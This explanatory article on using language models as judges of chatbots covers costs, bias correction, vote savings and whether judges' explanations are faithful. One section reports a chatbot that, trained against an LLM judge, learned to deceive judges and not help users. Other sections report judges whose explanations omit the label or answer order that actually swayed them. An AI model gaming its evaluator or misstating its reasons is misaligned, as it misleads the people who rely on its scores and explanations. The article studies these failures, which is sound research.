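The number of verdicts depends heavily on the format. Suppose a developer wants to rank 20 chatbots on MT-bench:

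| Format | Calculation | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of chatbots, in both orders | 190 pairs × 80 questions × 2 turns × 2 orders | 60,800 |
| Each chatbot against one outside rival, in both orders | 20 × 80 × 2 × 2 | 6,400 |
| A separate score for each reply | 20 × 80 × 2 | 3,200 |

With 20 chatbots, comparing every pair takes 19 times as many verdicts as scoring each reply, and with n chatbots it takes n − 1 times as many. Adding a 21st chatbot would require 6,400 new pairwise verdicts but only 160 new scores.

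The GPT-4o judge in the cost table compared each pair of replies in both orders, so the $2 covered 1,000 verdicts, all without explanations. At that price, 60,800 verdicts would cost about $122 and 3,200 would cost about $6. Arena-Hard's usual judge costs ten times as much for the same instructions, which would raise those totals to about $1,200 and $64. People would need to see each pair only once, but 30,400 comparisons at 30 cents each would cost about $9,100.

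Having an LLM score each answer separately is cheaper than having it compare answers in pairs, but produces more ties. In the MT-bench experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's single scores agreed with people six or seven percentage points less often than its pairwise verdicts when ties were counted, but about equally often when ties were excluded.

The difference comes mostly from ties. GPT-4 and the rater both picked a winner in 64% of first-turn comparisons when GPT-4 compared the replies directly, but in only 58% when it scored them separately, since two good replies can easily both get an 8. When both formats produced a winner, they chose the same one at least 95% of the time. Single scoring therefore works well for finding large differences between many chatbots, while direct comparison is better for choosing between two similar ones.

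AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use the middle option, comparing every chatbot with the same rival, so the number of verdicts grows only in proportion to the number of chatbots. But a chatbot's result depends on the choice of rival. If nearly every chatbot beats the rival almost every time, their win rates will bunch together near 100%, making it hard to tell which is best.

### How unreliable verdicts can produce a reliable ranking

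A judge can be wrong about many individual replies and still rank chatbots correctly, provided its errors don't favour one of them. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of comparisons. A judge matches people's choices 85% of the time, and its errors are equally likely in either direction. It will choose A in this share of comparisons:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

A's lead shrinks but does not disappear, and with enough verdicts the judge will almost certainly put A first. Now suppose the judge still matches people 85% of the time, but all its errors favour B. It will choose A in only 60% − 15% = 45% of comparisons, so more verdicts make the wrong ranking more certain:

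| Judge | Share of verdicts for A | Chance that A comes first after 100 verdicts | After 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% agreement, errors in both directions | 57% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 68% agreement, errors in both directions | 53.6% | 76% | 99% |
| 85% agreement, all errors favour B | 45% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

The judge with 68% agreement is far more useful than the one in the last row. These figures assume that each verdict is about a different question, because a judge asked about the same replies again would mostly repeat its earlier errors.

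AlpacaFarm's results show both sides of this. Its simulated raters matched the majority of human workers only 65% of the time, yet the rank correlation between the simulated and human results for whole systems was 0.98. Four of those systems were existing models that both groups judged against Davinci003:

| Model | Win rate with simulated raters | Win rate with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
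| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | +9.2 points |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | +8.5 points |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | −8.1 points |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | +4.8 points |

The order is the same in both columns because the models' scores are far apart. But the simulated raters overrated ChatGPT by more than eight points and underrated Davinci001 by about as much. If people had preferred Davinci001 by ten points, errors of this size would have reversed the ranking.

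Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one chatbot by up to 15 points and underrate another by as much. Without further information about the judge's errors, we can be certain that it ranks two chatbots correctly only if their true gap is more than 30 points. Leading chatbots often differ by a few points at most, and guaranteeing the right order for a gap of two points would require agreement above 99% for every chatbot. This is a worst case, and real judges usually do better.

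A judge is especially likely to make one kind of one-sided error when it assesses models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then uses its own answers to mark two other models. Both models get the same 80 right, but model A also corrects five of the judge's mistakes and model B corrects 15. Their true scores are 85 and 95, but the judge marks every correction as an error, so it gives A 95 and B 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever all the models correctly answer every question that the judge answers correctly. Real models don't fit that pattern exactly, and when the team used answers from Llama 3 70B to mark the ten leading models on MMLU, the order changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

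### How many votes can verdicts replace?

Statisticians can remove a judge's bias by collecting human votes on a random sample of the comparisons. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimate a chatbot's win rate like this:

1. Have the judge decide every comparison.
2. Have people vote on a random sample of them.
3. Check whether the judge favours the chatbot more in that sample than it does overall.
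4. Adjust the human win rate for the difference.

The formula is:

estimate = human win rate in sample − α × (judge's win rate in sample − judge's win rate overall)

Here α depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow human votes. Suppose people prefer a chatbot in 58% of 400 sampled comparisons, while the judge prefers it in 64% of the same 400 but only 60% of all 20,000. The sample probably contained slightly too many questions that suited this chatbot. If α is 0.7, the corrected win rate is 58 − 0.7 × 4, or 55.2%. If the judge overrated the chatbot by another ten points everywhere, the result would be the same, because the correction uses only the difference between the judge's two win rates.

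The verdicts make the estimate more precise, so the developer needs fewer votes. With unlimited verdicts and the best value of α, the share of votes saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and votes. Each remaining vote is then worth this many ordinary votes:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If both chatbots win about half the time and the judge's errors are symmetric, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one:

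| Agreement with votes | ρ | Votes saved | Value of each remaining vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% | 1.15 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% | 1.96 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% | 5.3 |

GPT-4 agreed with human votes about 85% of the time on MT-bench, and recent judges agree with Arena votes about 68% of the time. A developer who wanted the precision of 1,000 human votes would still need about 510 at 85% agreement and 870 at 68%. Both agreement rates leave out ties, so they probably overstate the saving on a set of comparisons that includes them. Cutting the number of human votes by 90% would take about 97% agreement, well above the rate at which people agree with one another.

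Experiments give similar results. Zhou, Song and Zanette found that judges without extra training saved at most 12.2% of human votes. Training the judge on existing votes about other chatbots raised the maximum to 24.8%. By the formula, these savings correspond to the judge agreeing with humans about 67% and 75% of the time on balanced choices. A developer can also predict the saving from a small set of votes before paying for a large one.

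Dorner and colleagues prove that, when votes and verdicts are both yes-or-no results, this correction is at least as good as any method that is right on average, uses a random sample of votes and ignores the content of the replies. They also prove that the judge can make each human vote worth at most two when its agreement rate is no higher than the score of the model it evaluates.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misjudges 100 of the 1,000 answers. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the model's mistakes but also rejects 100 correct answers. That gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each human label worth about 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that accepted every answer would have the same 90% agreement rate but save no labels.

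This factor-of-two theorem fits questions with right answers better than it fits chat. In a chat comparison, the model's score is its win rate. If a new chatbot wins 55% of the time and the judge has 68% agreement, the chatbot scores below the judge, so the theorem doesn't apply. The general formula still does, and it gives a factor of only about 1.15. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-bench and found that it came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it.

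Some situations allow larger savings:

- If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four. In tests on MMLU, strong judges passed the factor of two when they marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B.
- If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, even a judge weaker than the model may be accurate enough.
- If the judge reports how confident it is instead of just yes or no, its verdicts carry more information. This helped consistently on MMLU, though the factor stayed below two for the strongest models.

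The limit also applies only to measuring a win rate accurately. A developer who just wants to know whether a new version is obviously broken may need no human votes.

Many evaluations skip the human sample and accept whatever bias the judge has. The 2026 paper *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reports that most evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rules of thumb such as combining several prompts. Its method builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, if a judge approves 90% of good replies, 20% of bad ones and 69% of a chatbot's replies overall, the share of good replies is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. But error rates measured on old chatbots may not hold for new ones. If a new chatbot's bad replies are unusually fluent and the judge approves 30% of them, the true share is 65%.

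### Correcting individual verdicts

Removing the bias from a win rate doesn't fix the verdicts behind it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a small number of human ratings to predict how people would judge each reply or pair of replies. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge's score is stretched and shifted:

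judge's score = β × people's score + γ × features of the reply

The features can include length or formatting, and γ measures how differently the judge and people treat them. Bridge first converts the judge's probabilities for each possible verdict into a score. It then estimates β and γ from the human ratings and uses these to infer people's score from the judge's.

Suppose a judge gives reply A a 90% chance of being better, or odds of 9 to 1. If β is 3 and features have no effect, the judge's log-odds are three times too large. Dividing them by three gives a 68% chance that people prefer A. The predicted winner is the same, but a developer can use the corrected figure to decide how much to trust the prediction.

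The team tested Bridge with six judges on Chatbot Arena votes and on BigGen Bench, a set of replies that people had scored against detailed criteria. Fitted on 20 to 320 human ratings, Bridge predicted people's judgments better than the judges' raw verdicts and gave more realistic probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the basic correction, without any features. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped, but Bridge did at least as well on Chatbot Arena and clearly better on BigGen Bench.

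The estimates of γ also showed that all six judges valued length less than people did on both datasets. In the Arena, the judges also valued creative and engaging replies less than people did, and bold text more. The usual correction for length is designed for judges that like long replies too much, so applying it here would have moved the verdicts further from people's.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length improved results on LLMBar, where length was unrelated to quality. It made results worse on SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, because people scored longer summaries higher. A developer therefore needs some human ratings just to find out which way to correct.

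Bridge assumes that it includes every important feature and that the judge's score is a stretched and shifted version of people's. If either assumption is false, the corrected verdicts can still be wrong. A correction estimated from many chatbots can also miss an error that affects only one of them.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human ratings. The method measures how much a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as formatting. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that such a change is unlikely to make a noticeable difference. On Arena-Hard, the adjusted results correlated with the originals at 0.61 to 0.99. The method limits the effect of errors that someone has measured, but it doesn't bring the scores closer to people's preferences.

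### When a chatbot trains against the judge

Developers also use LLM judges to train chatbots, in place of a reward model built from human votes. This could save far more labour than using them for testing, but it demands much more of the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this use in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

They treated the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the correct ones. They trained smaller Qwen 3 models to reproduce those scores, some as ordinary judges that gave a score at once and others as reasoning judges that worked through an analysis first. Each judge then scored the replies of three small chatbots as they trained. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the chatbots' replies to 1,000 new requests. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b beforehand, using Krippendorff's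 alpha, and what happened to the chatbots:

| Judge used in training | Agreement beforehand | Chatbots' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| The same size, with marking criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion parameters, trained without gpt-oss-120b's analyses | 0.85 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion parameters, trained on those analyses | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
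| Reasoning, 8 billion parameters, trained on those analyses | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement, measured before it was used to train chatbots, did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, while one with lower agreement produced chatbots that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Every judge ended up giving nearly the maximum score to the chatbots trained with it. With larger ordinary judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b still began to fall, but later.

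The reasoning judges' apparent success was also misleading. When the researchers read the replies of one highly rated chatbot, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of helping users. Its replies also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, this eight-billion-parameter chatbot scored about 90%, ahead of several leading models. Checking a chatbot with a second LLM judge is therefore not a reliable safeguard. The experiment used no human votes, so it didn't measure how far the chatbots' scores departed from people's preferences, but few people would have wanted such replies.

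Agreement on a test set does not carry over to training because it is an average over the test replies, while training favours the replies that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge badly overrates one kind of reply that appears once in 10,000. A test set of 738 replies, the size used in this study, has a 93% chance of containing none, in which case the flaw would not affect the measured agreement. But a chatbot may write more than a million replies during training, including about a hundred of that kind. Each high score would make similar replies more likely, until the chatbot usually wrote them.

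This need not conflict with Frick and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy on individual votes predicted how popular its chatbot became. Their chatbots learned from a fixed set of choices and could not keep testing the reward model with new replies. Agreement measured beforehand is a better guide to such limited training than to training in which the judge scores every new attempt. A developer who picks the best of hundreds of versions by their Arena-Hard scores is also selecting partly for the judge's mistakes, though much less intensively.

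Using a judge in training also requires a lot of computing. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges on 32 processors for about 120 hours in a full training run, the same number of processors they used to train the chatbot itself. Training took about six times as long when the judges compared replies in pairs as when they scored each one separately. To catch the kind of failure they found, a developer would also need people to compare replies from the latest version of the chatbot periodically during training, because votes on earlier versions would not cover the replies it had since learned to write.

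## Do a judge's explanations show why it decided?

A judge's explanations don't reliably show why it decided. When researchers attached irrelevant labels to replies, many verdicts changed, but the judges attributed them to the content of the replies. Explanations can still be useful, because some name mistakes that a reader can check.

Zheng and colleagues called LLM judges explainable because each verdict comes with reasons. Those reasons might persuade a reader that the verdict is right, point out real faults in a reply, or show what caused the verdict. An explanation can do one of these well and fail at the others.

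### A convincing explanation that missed an error

Zheng and colleagues illustrated the interpretability of GPT-4's judgments with a question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to LLaMA's and called Vicuna's "relevant and accurate". But Vicuna had written that bond purchases could make mortgages and car loans more expensive, when they normally make them cheaper. Extra demand raises the price of bonds, which lowers the return they pay, and interest rates on loans tend to fall too.

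GPT-4 did not mention this error, but it was right that LLaMA's answer was repetitive, which makes its explanation persuasive. However, GPT-4 might actually have chosen Vicuna's answer because it was longer and better laid out.

Another example in the same paper is more informative about causes. GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times it preferred the first answer as more detailed. It cited advice on dress and language when GPT-3.5's answer came first, and advice on titles and eye contact when Vicuna's did. Both explanations refer to things the answers contain, and either could convince someone who read it alone, but neither mentions the order, which was the only thing that had changed.

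### Do people find the explanations reasonable?

A judge's explanations usually show why it decided. In the MT-bench experiment, when a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation as "a judgment that disagrees with your choice". The rater could call it wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change their vote. Raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If both figures cover all the disagreements, raters accepted the reasoning but kept their vote in 41%. The English teachers in Chiang and Lee's story experiment also approved of ChatGPT's reasons.

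Zheng and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones, which is plausible in some cases. In one of their examples, a user asked for headlines about bio-energy that also addressed its ethical dilemmas. GPT-4's explanation included the objection that none of one chatbot's headlines mentioned ethics. A rater who had overlooked this could confirm it in seconds and would have good reason to change their vote.

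But raters click the same button whether they are correcting a mistake or giving up a sound choice because GPT-4 argued well. The Japan example shows that GPT-4 can argue plausibly for either side of a close comparison. Some raters might also have changed their votes just because they learned that someone disagreed, or because they reread the replies.

An experiment could separate correction from persuasion by using comparisons with a known better answer:

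1. Ask people to vote.
2. Show some of them an argument by GPT-4 against their choice, whether that choice was right or wrong.
3. Ask the others to look again, without showing them an argument.
4. Compare how often people switch in each group.

If the arguments correct mistakes, people who chose wrongly should switch much more often than people who chose correctly. If 34% of the first group and 5% of the second switched, the arguments would mostly be correcting errors. If the figures were 34% and 30%, the arguments would be persuading people almost regardless of who was right. A group that looked again without seeing an argument would show how often people switch anyway. Zheng and colleagues showed raters explanations only when they disagreed with GPT-4, and included neither comparison.

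### Do explanations mention what changed the verdict?

Researchers can test whether a judge's explanations are accurate by changing an irrelevant detail while keeping the replies the same. If the verdict changes, that detail caused the change, and an accurate explanation should mention it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 100 pairs of answers to questions on Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. They added a sentence about each text to the prompt, for example that it dated from 1950 or 2025, or that a person or a language model had written it. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

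With the first Reddit answer labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points. The table gives this difference for several pairs of labels:

| Labels (favoured label first) | Judge | Reddit answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 1950 | GPT-4o | 30 points | 16 points |
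| 2025 and 1950 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 points | 4 points |
| Human and language model | GPT-4o | 4 points | 16 points |
| Human and language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 points | 22 points |
| Human expert and unknown source | GPT-4o | 18 points | Not tested |

With only 100 pairs in each test, differences of four to six points could be chance, but the larger ones are hard to attribute to chance. A difference of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

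The judges gave about 3,400 explanations, one for each of 100 pairs in 34 combinations of judge, texts and labels, and none mentioned a label. They wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. A judge can fairly consider the date of a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but a judge that relied on the date should have mentioned it.

The prompt in this study asked for the verdict before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the verdict. Zheng and colleagues asked for the explanation first, so it could affect the verdict, but this did little to protect GPT-4 from order bias. When they removed both the request for an explanation and the instructions to ignore order, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65% to 62.5%, a difference of two questions out of 80.

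A judge asked to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict may still decide first. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books costing $100, $90 and $90, and two chatbots give the total as $115 and $295. GPT-4 began by declaring $295 correct, then listed the three prices accurately but added them up to $295. When asked the question separately, it gave the right total, $280. GPT-4 had apparently fitted its calculation to the chatbot's answer instead of basing its verdict on the calculation.

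### A larger test with smaller judges

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026) used a similar causal design to test five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In most of their tests, the judges compared two summaries of a document, both written by one language model to be equivalent. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

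The judges saw the pairs without labels, then with labels stating that a language model had written summary 1 and an older kind of program had written summary 2. In further rounds, the researchers swapped these labels or used official-looking ones that carried no information. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons:

| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Uninformative labels |
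|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The summaries stayed the same, so the labels did change the verdicts. But swapping the labels did not reverse the preference, so the judges were not simply favouring whichever summary carried the language-model label. The labels also seem to matter mainly when the summaries differ at least slightly, since the judges called a tie about 98% of the time when the two were identical.

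The evidence about explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases where labels had not changed the verdict and measured how much the explanation had changed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average was between 0.75 and 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. However, by their formula, a score of 0.5 already means no similarity, and two explanations of the same comparison should have something in common, so the figures are hard to accept as reported. The judge could also have given the same reasons in different words.

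A test with padding is easier to interpret. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. GPT-3.5 had done something similar in the 2023 test with padded lists. It cited reworded definitions in an answer about molecular biology as a sign of a more comprehensive explanation, so a reader could see that both the stated reason and the verdict were bad.

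### Building the verdict from the reasons

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a procedure that makes judges record their evidence before deciding. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages as evidence. It then scores both summaries using only those notes, which it cannot change, and the scores determine the verdict. Under this procedure, adding the original labels changed the share of verdicts for summary 1 by at most about one percentage point.

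Most of those verdicts were ties, which was usually the right answer for these pairs. The ordinary prompt never produced a tie, although it allowed one. The result is promising for nearly equal texts but does not show that the procedure works as well when one reply is better. Tapwal and colleagues also note that ignoring labels is necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge could ignore every label and still misreport which quality of the text decided its verdict.

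Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tied the verdict more closely to the reasons. For about 5,100 battles from Search Arena, GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12 per battle, and checked which of them each reply supported. Each reply got a score from these checks, and the higher-scoring reply won unless the scores were nearly equal. A developer can therefore see which missing facts made a reply lose. The researchers consider ordinary written explanations less useful for this because such explanations have no fixed structure.

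When the user chose a winner, this method picked the same one in 54% of battles. It called many of the others ties, and when it did pick a winner, it agreed with the user 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 judging in the ordinary way agreed 68% of the time when it picked a winner, so the clearer explanation did not lower non-tie agreement.

The fact list accurately explains only the final step of the verdict, where a program compares the scores. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 considered a fact important or decided that a reply supported it. Facts also leave out much of what users want. One user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred a reply about varieties and cooking methods, but a reply about history and nutrition had the higher fact score.

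### How much of a preference can words express?

Calculating a verdict from written reasons works only to the extent that people's preferences can be written down. Spangher and colleagues measured this in seven fields, using 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts. Their 42 tasks included predicting which code changes a project accepted, which papers won prizes and which stories readers upvoted.

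For each task, they compared predictions based on written criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, which also received the scores on those criteria. On the same scale as in their comparison of base and post-trained judges, where guessing gives 0.50, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is:

share captured = (score using criteria − 0.5) / (score of trained model − 0.5)

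For upvoted stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The share is therefore 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%.

The trained models did better in nearly all tasks. Spangher and colleagues conclude that written criteria can express at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and individual tasks can fall lower, as the stories did. The percentages are shares of what the trained model could predict, not of everything that influences people's choices.

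Adding more criteria would probably not close the gap. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the team estimated a ceiling of 0.668. The best possible judge would have raised the score by at most about 0.03 in any task. However, the criteria came from existing guides and rubrics or from a language model. No expert in these fields wrote any specifically for the study, and an experienced editor might have found something missing from them.

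One set of 22 stories about a necromancer shows how the two methods differ. The top story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue and rising tension. The trained model's top story was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each method ranked the other's top story about tenth. Nobody had voted on these stories, so the example can't show which method was right.

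If 144 criteria can't capture everything predictable about readers' choices, a judge's short paragraph is unlikely to do so. A judge may match people better if it responds to qualities it can't put into words, but then its explanation will be incomplete. Restricting it to what it can write down could make the explanation complete, but its decisions would miss part of what people like.

This limit may be less strict for a single verdict, because its explanation can cite a particular sentence or plot twist, while the criteria had to apply to thousands of texts. The 42 tasks also did not include chatbot votes. The closest equivalent was votes by online communities, which written criteria captured less well than choices by expert panels.

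### Are people's reasons any better?

People also give inaccurate reasons for their choices. Spangher and colleagues cite research showing that experts are poor at identifying which cues drive their predictions, and that scientific reviewers make an overall judgment first and then use formal criteria to justify it. Some court judges have described deciding by hunch and working out the reasoning later.

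People's votes on chatbots may also depend on things they would not mention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that models given only the surface form of two replies could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-bench. Surface form can reflect real quality, so this does not prove the voters were superficial.

It would therefore be unfair to reject LLM judges for failing a test that people might fail too. But people's failures wouldn't make the LLM judges' explanations accurate. LLM judges also have one practical advantage over people, because a developer can rerun a comparison with one detail changed, while a person may remember the first version.

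A better defence of explanations is that they can identify checkable faults, which are worth knowing about whatever caused the verdict. If a judge points out that a reply gives the wrong date, a developer can look up the date and correct the reply. Even the false total of $295 was useful, because anyone who added up the three amounts would have found GPT-4's mistake.

This defence depends on judges noticing the faults that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested judges with edits that should not affect a verdict and with very small edits that should. Judges that scored well for ignoring the irrelevant edits (0.945) scored only 0.319 for responding to the ones that mattered. So a judge's failure to mention any errors is poor evidence that a reply is correct.

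Even when a judge names a real and important fault, that fault may not be the only reason the reply lost. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of decisions made under fixed rules, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough for a refusal. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. That reason was correct, but if the family had only reduced its assets, it would have been refused again. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one correct reason in full, 37% had this problem.

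A chatbot's reply can also lose for several reasons at once. If a developer corrects the error named in the judge's explanation, the reply may still lose because it is shorter than the other one. To test whether the error mattered, the developer can correct only that error and run the judge again, presenting the two replies in both orders. If the verdict changes, the error probably mattered. If it doesn't, either the error was irrelevant or something else was enough to decide the verdict. The developer can tell which by removing other differences between the replies, first one at a time and then together.
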